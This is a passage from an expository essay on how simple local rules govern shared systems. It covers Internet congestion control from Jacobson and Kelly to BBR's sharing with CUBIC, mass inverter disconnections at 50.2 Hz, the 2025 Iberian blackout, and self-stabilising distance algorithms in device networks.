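If the senders add to speed up and subtract to slow down, the gap between them never changes. If they multiply for both, the ratio never changes, so A always has eight times as much as B. Multiplying to speed up and subtracting to slow down drives the smaller sender out. All four rules use the link about equally well and respond correctly to overload, so total traffic alone would give an engineer little reason to prefer any of them.

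Chiu and Jain proved the general version for any number of senders using linear rules. When senders get only the one-bit signal, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. A purely additive increase reaches equal shares fastest. If the senders cut their rates by a fifth instead of a half, the total fluctuates less, but each cut closes only a fifth of the gap between their rates.

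Senders reach equal shares whatever rates they start from, which is useful when senders can join and leave. A new sender starts near zero, and the same rules bring it up to an equal share without any announcement. When a sender leaves, the others take up the free capacity as they continue to increase their rates. Jacobson saw this in his test, where the remaining connections redistributed the link's capacity after one had finished.

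The model's weak point is its assumption that all senders receive the same signal at the same time, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, describe as well known to be unrealistic. When a real queue overflows, the router may discard a packet from A and none from B. If the faster sender loses packets more often, as one would expect, the rates should still move closer together, but less regularly than in the table. Chiu and Jain warned that convergence was not guaranteed if some senders got their feedback much later than others.

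In practice, the shares are uneven. In Jacobson's test, two of the four connections ended up with 8 kilobytes per second and two with 4.5, because the slower two were sending to older receivers that acknowledged packets in batches. Jacobson concluded that the computers at the ends of a connection can keep the network from overloading but can't ensure fair shares, since all the traffic is visible only at the routers.

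### The problem that the senders solve together

A real network has many links, and each connection crosses several of them, so a fair division is no longer obvious. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) extended the analysis to networks of any size in *Rate control in communication networks*. They found that senders following rules of this type jointly solve an optimisation problem, though no sender has enough information to write it down.

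In the version that Kelly sets out in the later paper, each link returns congestion signals on a fraction of its packets, and the fraction rises with the load. One can think of it as the link's price. Every sender then follows the same rule:

change in rate = κ × (w − rate × sum of prices along the path)

The constant w sets the steady increase, and κ sets how quickly the sender adjusts. The other term is the decrease, which is proportional to the number of congestion signals that come back. The sender only has to count these signals, so it doesn't need to know the prices or the number of links on its path. The rate stops changing when it equals w divided by the sum of the prices.

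Kelly and colleagues proved that the rates settle at the same point wherever they start. With fixed weights, this point maximises the sum of w × log(rate) over all senders, minus a cost for congestion at the links. This allocation is called proportionally fair. Because of the logarithm, doubling a slow sender's rate adds as much to the sum as doubling a fast sender's.

A small network with two links, each with a capacity of 100, illustrates the effect. One sender's path crosses both links, and each link also carries traffic from one other sender. If the weights are equal, maximising the sum of the logarithms of the three rates is the same as maximising their product.

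| Allocation | Long path | Each short path | Total | Product of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 50 | 50 | 150 | 125,000 |
| Proportionally fair | 33.3 | 66.7 | 166.7 | 148,148 |
| Largest total | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

The proportionally fair allocation gives the sender on the long path less capacity, because each unit it sends uses capacity on two links, but it still gives that sender some. The senders reach this allocation because the long-path sender receives signals from both links and therefore backs off twice as much.

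The proof of stability shows that each adjustment to the set of rates increases the quantity being maximised, so the rates can't circle or drift and must settle where that quantity is greatest. The mathematics came ten years after the rule, and Jacobson had not set out to solve a maximisation problem. The University of Cambridge's *Design and optimization of communication networks*, an account of the research written for a national assessment, says the work showed there was no reason in principle why control by the end computers could not scale to a network of any size.

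Two qualifications apply to the Internet as it is. TCP's actual rule corresponds to a slightly different optimisation problem, in which connections with long round trips count for less. A sender adds one packet per round trip, so one with a longer round trip speeds up more slowly. Kelly's formula for the resulting rate, when losses are rare, is approximately

rate = (1 / round-trip time) × √(2 / share of packets lost)

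At a loss rate of 1%, a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip sends about 141 packets per second, while one with a 200-millisecond round trip sends about 71. Kelly shows that this difference can also distort investment. A company choosing where to put a server may get better speeds from a nearby site behind two congested links than from a distant site behind one, so the rule gives the company an incentive to use more of the scarce capacity.

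The proof above also assumes that signals arrive instantly, but real ones are at least one round trip old. Senders that correct too strongly on old information overshoot, as drivers do in dense traffic. According to Kelly, the increase rule determines whether delay destabilises the rates, while the decrease rule mainly affects how much they fluctuate at random. Changing the rule to share capacity more fairly, by removing its bias against long round trips, can therefore easily make the rates unstable.

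### When transfers keep arriving and finishing

So far we have assumed that senders are permanent, but most people open a page or download a file and then stop. Even if a network shared its capacity perfectly among the transfers in progress, it could still fail if new transfers arrived faster than old ones finished.

Kelly and Williams (2004), in *Fluid Model for a Network Operating Under a Fair Bandwidth-Sharing Policy*, study a model in which transfers of random size start at random times on each route and share the links fairly until they finish. The model is stable if the number of unfinished transfers keeps returning to zero instead of growing without limit. The condition for stability is that the average load on every link (the number of new transfers per second times their average size) is below the link's capacity.

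Suppose a link carries 100 megabits per second and the average file is 8 megabits. If ten new transfers start each second, the load is 80 megabits per second and the link eventually clears any backlog. If 13 start each second, the load is 104 megabits per second and the backlog grows by 4 megabits every second, however fairly the senders share the link.

A network can't be stable if the load exceeds capacity. Under fair sharing, a load below capacity is enough for stability, a result that Kelly and Williams take from earlier work. This isn't true of every way of sharing. In the network with two links, suppose that transfers on the short paths have absolute priority and occupy each link half of the time. A long transfer can move only when both links are free at once, which is a quarter of the time. If long transfers add a load of 40 to each link, both links have a load of 90 out of 100, yet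 the long transfers accumulate without limit. Fair sharing prevents this because the long transfers gain a larger share of the capacity as their number grows.

The original proofs assumed that file sizes follow an exponential distribution, and Kelly and Williams named other distributions as an open question. Mathematicians have since extended the result to a wide class of them. A more awkward assumption is that rates settle much faster than transfers come and go. Many real transfers are so short that they end during slow start, before they have met any congestion. (The section on device networks takes up the mathematics of changing membership.)

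### Senders that follow different rules

All of these results assume that senders follow the same type of rule, and for some years most did. The successors of Jacobson's algorithm, Reno and the newer CUBIC, which became the default in Linux, differ in how fast they speed up, but both keep speeding up until a queue overflows. Many routers have very large queues, and senders that slow down only after a loss keep them full, which delays video calls and games on the same link.

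Google introduced a different approach, BBR ("bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time"), in 2016. BBR estimates how fast the path can deliver data and how long the round trip takes when queues are empty, and sends at the estimated speed. In one of every eight round trips it tries a rate 25% higher to see whether more gets through. The first version largely ignored packet loss.

Researchers got conflicting results when BBR shared a link with older algorithms such as CUBIC. An early Google presentation suggested that BBR was generous to CUBIC, but other teams found that one BBR connection took 35 to 40% of a link against as many as 16 CUBIC connections. With 16, an equal share would have been about 6%. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, by Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, explained both findings in 2019.

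When BBR tries its higher rate, the queue overflows and all senders lose packets. The CUBIC senders slow down, but BBR doesn't. More of its data gets through than before, so it raises its estimate of the available speed. This would continue until BBR had the whole link, but BBR limits its data in transit to twice its estimated speed times its estimated round-trip time when the queue is empty.

When the queue is large, one can calculate where that limit takes effect. Let c be the link's speed, q the size of the queue, which is normally full, and p the CUBIC senders' combined share of both the link's speed and the queue.

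- BBR's estimate of its speed is (1 − p)c.
- To measure the empty round trip, BBR briefly almost stops sending. Its own packets drain from the queue, but the CUBIC packets, pq of them, are still there. BBR therefore measures a round trip of pq/c.
- The limit is twice the product of the two, 2p(1 − p)q.
- BBR's packets in the queue amount to (1 − p)q. They reach the limit when 2p = 1, so p is one half.

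BBR takes about 40% of the link, which is half minus the time it loses to the pauses, however many CUBIC senders it competes with. That is slightly less than an equal share against one CUBIC sender, but about ten times what each CUBIC sender gets when there are sixteen. Reno and CUBIC senders don't count their competitors either, but they lose packets more often when they have more competitors, so each sender's share shrinks.

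Ware and colleagues tested the explanation by doubling the safety limit. The same calculation then predicts that BBR will take 75% of the queue, and their modified version settled at that share. Their full model predicted BBR's speed against CUBIC with a median error of 5%. They also found that BBR had seemed generous earlier because the measurements were short. Against CUBIC in a large queue, BBR can need minutes to reach its final share.

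BBR carries about 40% of Internet traffic by volume, according to an estimate cited by Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*. Google has revised it twice, in 2019 and 2023, partly to make it share capacity better. Sarpkaya's group ran all three versions against CUBIC and Reno on a national test network, with queues from small to very large, and repeated each experiment three times.

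| Version | Result against loss-based senders |
|---|---|
| BBRv1 (2016) | More than its fair share with small queues, less with large ones |
| BBRv2 (2019) | Less than its fair share with both; CUBIC dominates it in large queues |
| BBRv3 (2023) | Fairer than the first version, slightly less fair than the second |

The 2019 model, which Ware and colleagues used to reconcile the measurements, still predicted the first version of BBR well. Neither it nor a later model of the second version correctly described BBRv3, the newest version, so nobody currently has a tested theory of how BBRv3 shares a link.

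Measurements over Wi-Fi, where link speed varies, add to the uncertainty. In *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025), BBRv1 often exceeded 7.5 megabits per second while CUBIC stayed below 5, and BBRv2 sometimes fell below 2. BBRv3 and CUBIC swung in opposite directions, with one rising towards 7.5 while the other dropped to between 2 and 3. Such swings could disrupt a video call even if the average shares were equal. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (2025) reports that BBRv3 is substantially more stable than its predecessors and coexists better with CUBIC, but that the result depends on how the router manages its queue. BBRv3 dominated CUBIC less under CAKE than under FQ-CoDel, two schemes that keep different connections' packets apart. This supports Jacobson's view that fair sharing needs some help from the routers.

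### What a new rule has to show

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, updated its guidance on new algorithms in March 2025. The document is RFC 9743, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst. It asks for evidence on how an algorithm behaves alone and in company:

- Under extreme congestion, it should stop sending or slow to one packet per round trip, and then keep lengthening the pauses. This is the protection against another 1986.
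- It should avoid long queues and high rates of packet loss. The first version of BBR failed on loss when several BBR connections shared a link with a small queue.
- The IETF must examine how the algorithm affects connections that use the existing standards, including whether it can starve them. Harm includes added delay and lost packets as well as lost capacity.
- Tests must cover short transfers as well as long ones, and should cover wireless links, different ways of managing queues, and senders or receivers that break the rules.

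Duke and Fairhurst set no numerical thresholds for most of these, and an algorithm doesn't have to match CUBIC or Reno exactly. This flexibility is sensible, because a strict requirement to match would preserve the long queues those algorithms cause, but it leaves a good deal to judgement. An algorithm that takes 40% of a link it shares with sixteen others would clearly raise concern, but Duke and Fairhurst don't say at what percentage the concern begins. Experimental algorithms should not be the default anywhere, and should run only where someone is measuring them and can switch them off.

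The IETF cannot enforce any of this. CUBIC was already handling a significant fraction of TCP connections before anyone submitted a draft of it in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. Google contributed BBR to Linux in 2016, two years before its first draft. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that developers don't wait for a published specification.

Someone who writes their own software can also ignore congestion signals, and would often get more capacity that way. Other senders can't negotiate with or punish them, as AI agents that share a resource sometimes can, and can only slow down, which leaves more capacity for the offender. Routers are better placed to respond. Some networks have automatic circuit breakers that cut off or throttle traffic causing excessive congestion, and Jacobson suggested in 1988 that routers could discard most of the packets from any computer that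 takes more than its share.

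## Solar inverters and power plants that disconnect at the same moment

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. It also measures the grid's frequency and voltage, and disconnects the panels when either goes outside set limits. Like a computer on the Internet, an inverter acts on its own measurements without communicating with the others. But Internet senders usually lose packets at different moments, whereas every inverter in continental Europe measures practically the same frequency. If hundreds of thousands of them have the same frequency limit, they all disconnect together when the frequency crosses it.

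### One frequency from Portugal to Turkey

The European grid alternates at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). When power stations feed in more than customers use, their turbines speed up and the frequency rises, and when they feed in less, it falls. The frequency is the same from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey, apart from differences that last a few seconds at most, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators. A rooftop inverter can therefore detect whether the whole continent has too much power or too little by measuring the frequency where it is installed.

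Large power stations use grid frequency to correct the balance between supply and demand, but small solar units originally used it for safety. Engineers had built local networks only to deliver power to customers. If a fault cuts a street off from the main grid while its solar panels keep running, the wires stay live and can injure a repair crew. The frequency in such an isolated section soon drifts, so a deviation is a warning that the section may be cut off. In Germany, the rules required small units to disconnect at 50.2 Hz.

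This was sensible when solar units were few, because it protected people and losing a few megawatts when the grid had too much power did no harm. But by 2012, Germany had 25 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity.

### Nine gigawatts against a reserve of three

According to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*, about 9 GW of solar capacity, as much as 9 to 13 large power stations, would have shut down abruptly at a grid frequency of 50.2 Hz. The European reserve can make up for a loss of up to 3 GW. Grid operators sized it for the largest loss they expect from a single fault, the failure of two nuclear units on the same connection.

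Suppose a surplus of 2 GW has pushed the frequency up to 50.2 Hz. If 9 GW of generation then disconnects, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice what the reserve can cover.

The 9 GW is the units' maximum capacity. ENTSO-E assumes that solar units produce about three quarters of their maximum on a sunny day, so the loss would be just under 7 GW. However, ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) counted 14 GW of German capacity with the 50.2 Hz setting, which would mean a loss of more than 10 GW. Both losses are far above the reserve.

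ENTSO-E's 2014 study simulated a sudden 2 GW drop in consumption when demand was low and the frequency was 50.1 Hz. It assumed that Germany and Italy had completed their planned repairs.

| Frequency reaches | Small generators that disconnect (MW) |
|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 6,253 |
| 49.8 Hz | 142 |
| 49.7 Hz | 233 |
| 49.6 Hz | 342 |
| 49.5 Hz | 5,288 |

The first disconnection pulled the frequency below the lower limits of other generators, which then disconnected too. Within seconds the grid had lost over 12 GW of generation, and only automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers from 49 Hz downwards, could stop the frequency from falling further. ENTSO-E expected that, without the repairs, the first stage of load shedding would not be enough in sunny and windy conditions.

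No such cascade has happened at this scale, so the evidence consists of simulations and some near misses. In 2012 ENTSO-E saw no severe risk in normal operation, partly because high frequencies rarely occurred around midday. It also noted that inverters measure frequency slightly differently and react with different delays, so a slow rise would probably not disconnect them all at once. By 2014 it was more worried, because the frequency had reached about 50.1 Hz at midday on 4 May 2012 without any fault. From that level, one large loss of consumption could be enough to start a cascade.

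Inverters cause a second shock when they all reconnect together. Once the frequency falls back below 50.2 Hz, each inverter measures a normal frequency and switches on again. If 9 GW returns at once, the surplus pushes the frequency back up and the inverters disconnect again. Something similar happened on 4 November 2006, when a fault split the continental grid into three parts. In the part with a surplus, wind farms repeatedly disconnected and reconnected around 50.2 Hz, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E judged in 2012 that the same event would by then have caused a total blackout, because there was so much more solar power.

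To prevent this, ENTSO-E proposed that a small generator should reconnect only after the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for one to five minutes. It should then raise its output by no more than 20% of its maximum per minute. Under this rule, 9 GW would take at least five minutes to return. (Stock exchanges pause trading for a similar reason.)

### Spreading the limits or reducing output gradually

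The Bundesregierung's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), the German government's System Stability Ordinance, required grid companies to change existing inverters in one of two ways.

The preferred remedy was for each inverter to stay connected above 50.2 Hz and gradually lower its output as the frequency rises. The chapter *Active/Reactive Power Control and LVRT (Optional)* of an inverter manual gives the rate of reduction under the German standard as 40% of output per hertz. In Italy, the reduction starts at 50.3 Hz and is about twice as steep.

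If an inverter couldn't do this without being replaced, the company had to give it a new cut-off point between 50.25 and 51 Hz. The inverter still switches off completely, but the cut-off points are spread evenly over the total capacity in each operator's area. Each inverter also waits at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.

At 50.3 Hz, the frequency is 0.1 Hz above the point where inverters with the German gradient start reducing their output. They therefore reduce it by 0.1 Hz × 40% per Hz = 4%, which is 0.36 GW for 9 GW of solar power. With spread cut-off points, one eighth of the capacity has disconnected by 50.3 Hz, which removes 1.1 GW.

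| Frequency | Old rule: GW removed | Spread cut-off points: GW removed | Gradual reduction: GW removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50.3 Hz | 9 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 50.5 Hz | 9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 51.0 Hz | 9 | 9 | 2.9 |

Gradually reducing each inverter's output and spreading the cut-off points across inverters are both damping feedback, because they reduce output when there is too much power and stop when the surplus is gone. Gradual reduction is smoother, but spreading the cut-off points only requires a new setting, which made it suitable for old equipment. With spread cut-off points, the population as a whole responds gradually even though each inverter still disconnects abruptly.

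One rooftop solar system that switches off at 50.2 Hz is harmless. But hundreds of thousands of them had the same setting, so their simultaneous disconnection had a larger effect than the failure of any power station. A grid copes much more easily when systems disconnect a few at a time, as devices in a network usually do.

Spreading thresholds isn't always safe. The thresholds in Granovetter's crowd were evenly spread, but everyone rioted because each new rioter brought the crowd closer to the next person's threshold. An inverter that disconnects at 50.3 Hz has the opposite effect, because it lowers the frequency and so moves it away from the next inverter's limit.

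When the frequency is too low, the grid behaves like the crowd, because each generator that disconnects worsens the shortage and pulls the frequency towards the next generator's limit, as in the lower rows of the simulation. Spreading the lower limits would therefore not have stopped the cascade. The Bundesregierung instead required a single lower limit of 47.5 Hz for the solar units, well below the point where load shedding starts. For the same reason, ENTSO-E tolerates at most 2.35 GW of output with limits between 49 and 50 Hz, but up to 4.5 GW with a limit of 50.2 Hz. The 4.5 GW maximum can exceed the 3 GW reserve because the first generators to disconnect only cancel the surplus.

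### Changing 315,000 inverters

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by network operators and the solar industry, estimated that about 315,000 German solar systems needed new settings. All were larger than 10 kilowatts and had started operating since September 2005. Most needed a visit from a technician, because usually only much larger systems allowed remote access. The study estimated that the work would take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, and cost 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 550 euros per system. About two thirds of the systems would be set to disconnect at different frequencies, and the rest to reduce their output gradually.

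The ordinance set deadlines from August 2013 for the largest systems to December 2014 for the smallest. It exempted small rooftop systems and any system whose inverter would have had to be replaced. A second programme covered wind farms, biomass plants and other generators that would have disconnected at 49.5 Hz. According to BMWi, these had a total capacity of 27 GW at about 21,000 sites.

ENTSO-E calculated in 2014 that, even after Germany and Italy had finished these programmes, generators across the continent with a combined capacity of 8.2 GW would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E's limit was 6 GW of capacity, equivalent to the 4.5 GW of output above, so other countries had to change their generators' settings too.

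The general rule for new equipment is now the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016). Article 13, which Britain has kept in amended form as *General requirements for type A power-generating modules*, covers even very small generators. They must be able to reduce output when the grid frequency rises above a threshold, at a rate the grid operator sets. The operator may instead let them disconnect at randomised frequencies. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* says gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped to stabilise the frequency in some cases. The European Commission's *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a draft from July, would replace the 2016 regulation.

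### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain never had the 50.2 Hz problem. In 2012 its small solar units already stayed connected up to 51 Hz, and its larger renewable plants disconnected at different frequencies. But generators also disconnect when the voltage is too high, and on 28 April 2025 this led to the collapse of the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal, which left more than 50 million people without power.

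The collapse was the first of its kind in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026.

Voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without delivering any energy. Equipment raises the voltage around it when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise around them.

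The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power flows oscillate 0.63 times per second, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower oscillation, 0.2 times per second, runs across the continental grid |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units by 208 MW; local networks draw 317 MW more from the main grid |
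| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The oscillations contributed to the blackout indirectly. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. When the voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to connect the rest by hand, which they didn't have time to do.

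The generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and pushed the next generator over its limit. This is the same kind of amplifying feedback as in Granovetter's crowd, and it removed more than 2.5 GW of generation in 78 seconds.

The loss was less than the 3 GW that the continental grid should be able to withstand, so the size of the power shortage does not by itself explain the collapse. Spain and Portugal's automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it responds to low frequency and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that load shedding can make excess voltage worse. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the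 resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

### What the panel found about settings

Before the large disconnections, a rule shared by most of Spain's renewable plants was already pushing the voltage up. The plants operated with a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. If a group of plants absorbs 20 MVAr of reactive power for every 100 MW of output, a 500 MW fall in output reduces that absorption by 100 MVAr, regardless of the voltage. When many such plants cut their output together, for example because prices have turned negative, the voltage can change quickly.

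The plants' protection settings made matters worse. Generators disconnect at high voltage to avoid damage, which is reasonable for each plant. But Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the limit elsewhere was generally 420. Plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its permitted range but almost at the voltage where plants were allowed to disconnect.

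Some plants disconnected even earlier. The panel found limits set below the required values, and protection that acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. At least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), but the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the early ones. pv magazine reports that several owners said they had no fault records. Wrong settings clearly contributed to the cascade, but nobody knows by how much.

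Even less is known about rooftop solar. Grid companies had no production data for units under 1 MW. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered data showing that many small systems disconnected as the voltage rose, sometimes while the main grid's voltage was still within its normal range. These disconnections probably explain part of the 317 MW rise in the demand of local networks. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that a real increase in consumption could also have contributed. The panel said it had been unable to investigate small units in depth, so although there is good evidence that they mattered, the size of their effect is uncertain.

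The panel made 22 recommendations. Several of them change the rules that individual devices follow:

- Generators should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, instead of using a fixed power factor. A plant would then absorb more as the voltage rises, which is damping feedback like the gradual reduction in Germany.
- Operators should check protection limits and time delays, and small solar units should be able to stay connected through short periods of high voltage.
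- Spain should keep its grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin below the generators' limits.
- Shunt reactors should switch automatically.
- After any unexpected disconnection, operators should check whether the plant's settings were correct, even if nothing else went wrong.

The last recommendation could be particularly useful, because a wrong setting does no visible harm until many plants reach their limits together. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them.

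### The dispute over renewable energy

The blackout quickly set off an argument about Spain's energy policy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), in *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*, report that it raised doubts about the country's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, and that the government rejected those doubts. At the launch of the final report, ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also says that too much renewable energy was not the cause.

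I think the evidence mostly supports Cortinas, but renewables played a part. They supplied 82% of Spain's generation just before the collapse, according to NESO, Britain's grid operator, and Spanish rules did not require them to regulate voltage dynamically. A high share of renewables therefore left fewer plants to steady the voltage, and EPRI found that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025. But this followed from the rules, since modern inverters can control voltage if they are required and set up to do so. Several large conventional plants also fell short, providing the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and faced no financial penalty for this.

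Companies also disagree about who was responsible. Redeia, which owns the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, blamed power plants that failed to help maintain the voltage, which the utilities dispute (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two of those utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which describes a systemic problem with voltage control in Spain. Red Eléctrica had a representative on the panel, and after the final report it insisted that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel did not assign liability. *Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026) describes the problem as inconsistency, with each party working from its own understanding of the rules. This fits the panel's findings better than blaming one company or technology.

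## Device networks that keep working while members join and leave

Wireless sensors and phones often drop out of networks because a battery runs flat or the owner walks out of range. They usually leave a few at a time, which gives the remaining devices a chance to adjust, whereas hundreds of thousands of solar inverters could disconnect at once. How well the remaining devices adjust depends on their local rule and on the task. Two common tasks are finding the distance to the nearest source of something, such as an exit or an Internet gateway, and agreeing on an average, such as the temperature across a city.

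### Finding the distance to the nearest source

Suppose each device can measure the length of the link to each neighbour and receives that neighbour's current value. A source holds 0. Every other device adds the length of each link to the value at the other end and takes the smallest sum as its own value.

In a simple example, five devices, A to E, are in a line with 10 m between neighbours. A is the source and has the value 0, while the others start with an infinite value. In the first round B adds its 10 m distance from A to A's value and gets 10. C gets 20 in the second round, D gets 30 in the third and E gets 40 in the fourth. After that the values stop changing. Each device then has its correct distance from A, although none of them has a map.

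A sixth device, F, now joins 1 m beyond E. It takes the value 41 in the next round, and the other values stay the same. Then A leaves. B's only remaining neighbour is C, which has the value 20, so B takes 30. But C's 20 originally came from B and represents a route that ended at A.

| Rounds since A left | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 41 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 41 |
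| 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 42 | 41 |
| 6 | 70 | 62 | 52 | 44 | 43 |
| 20 | 84 | 76 | 66 | 58 | 57 |

E and F cause the slow climb. Each takes the other's value plus 1 m, so both rise by an average of only 1 m per round, and the other devices' values can't get far above theirs.

Suppose B also has a 500 m link to another source, which made no difference while A was present. After A leaves, the correct values are 500 for B and 530 for E. The network needs about 490 rounds to reach them, or eight minutes at one round per second. Without F, the shortest link would be 10 m and the network would need about 50 rounds. F changed no other device's value when it joined, but it made the recovery from A's departure ten times slower.

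Viroli, Audrito and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation*, call this the rising value problem and compare two remedies. In the CRF-gradient algorithm, a device whose value no longer has support from its neighbours raises it at a fixed speed, regardless of link length. Flex-Gradient (FLEX) accepts slightly distorted distances to recover faster and communicate less. They simulated 100 moving devices in an area of 200 by 20 m. The plain rule had the lowest average error when devices only moved about, but did badly when the source also switched to a different device every 200 seconds. CRF adapted fastest to the switches but settled with a larger error, and FLEX did well in both situations.

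Real devices also don't update in step, as those in the table do. *Convergence and Robustness Bounds for Distributed Asynchronous Shortest-Path* (2025) finds that the upper bounds on settling time and on error from noisy measurements are only P times those for devices in step, where P measures how irregular the timing is.

Constant noise can cause more trouble for accelerated versions of the rule, which let a device raise its value in larger steps when that value differs from its neighbours' figures by more than a set tolerance. *Stability and Resilience of Distributed Information Spreading in Aggregate Computing* (2021) shows that if link lengths keep changing and the tolerance is zero, values repeatedly climb to a ceiling and fall, however small the changes are. If the tolerance is sufficiently larger than the changes, the final error stays in proportion to them, but a very large tolerance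 slows convergence.

### Self-stabilisation

The distance rule is self-stabilising, which means it reaches one correct final state from any starting state, once its surroundings have stopped changing for long enough. The final state depends only on the inputs and on which devices are linked. The devices can run in any order, provided each keeps running.

The distance rule qualifies if the network contains a source. Suppose some devices hold values that are too low. A device can only compute such a value from a neighbour whose own value is too low, to which it adds the length of the link. The lowest of these values therefore rises by at least the shortest link length each round, until none are left. Values that are too high disappear sooner, because correct values spread outwards from the source by one link per round.

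Many simple rules don't have this property. Suppose every device in a network of heat sensors keeps the highest temperature it has measured or received. A faulty sensor reports 90°C for a second and then leaves. The other devices hold 90°C forever, because each keeps receiving it from its neighbours. A rule can also fail by letting values fall without limit or by oscillating, as when a device repeatedly sets its value to 1 minus its previous value and alternates between 0 and 1.

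Viroli and colleagues proved self-stabilisation for a large class of programs, including three general building blocks:

- **G** spreads information outwards from a source along the shortest paths. The distance rule is its simplest use.
- **C** collects information towards a source. Each device combines its own value with the subtotals it receives from devices further out, and a neighbour nearer the source picks up the result.
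- **T** handles time, for example by storing a value for ten minutes and then erasing it.

Each block avoids the failures above differently. In G, every link adds a positive length, so a false value can't sustain itself by travelling round a loop. In C, information flows only inwards, so no device's subtotal depends on itself. In T, the stored value gets closer to its final value with every step.

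Combining these blocks preserves the property. Suppose a program uses G to compute distances and C to add up readings along them. Once the distances have settled, C has fixed inputs, so the sums settle too, and then anything that uses the sums can settle. This reasoning works for a program of any length. An engineer can therefore assemble a new program from these blocks and know, without writing a new proof, that it will recover from any temporary disturbance.

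For example, Viroli and colleagues wrote a program that uses people's phones to estimate how many are watching each act at a street festival. G gives each phone its distance to the nearest act, C counts the phones in the crowd around that act, and T smooths the count. The same blocks can compute an average. C adds up the readings and counts the devices, one device divides the total by the count, and G sends the result back out.

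The theorem covers only the result after changes stop, so it doesn't limit how wrong the network can be while people at a festival are still moving. Viroli and colleagues tested this by swapping in other versions of the blocks that provably settle on the same result. One version of C splits each subtotal among several neighbours instead of sending it to one. In a simulation of 300 phones in the Italian city of Cesena, this made the crowd count much worse because the network was sparse and kept changing, but using FLEX for the distances largely fixed the problem. In a second simulation, of an evacuation alert, the same version of C reacted more slowly at first and then gave better results than the original. Engineers still need simulations to choose between versions, because the proof shows only that they eventually agree.

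### Programming the whole instead of the parts

The festival program is an example of macroprogramming because its instructions, such as "count the people nearest to each act", are for the whole crowd. It uses a form called aggregate computing, in which every phone repeatedly reads its sensors, computes a result, and broadcasts it to its neighbours.

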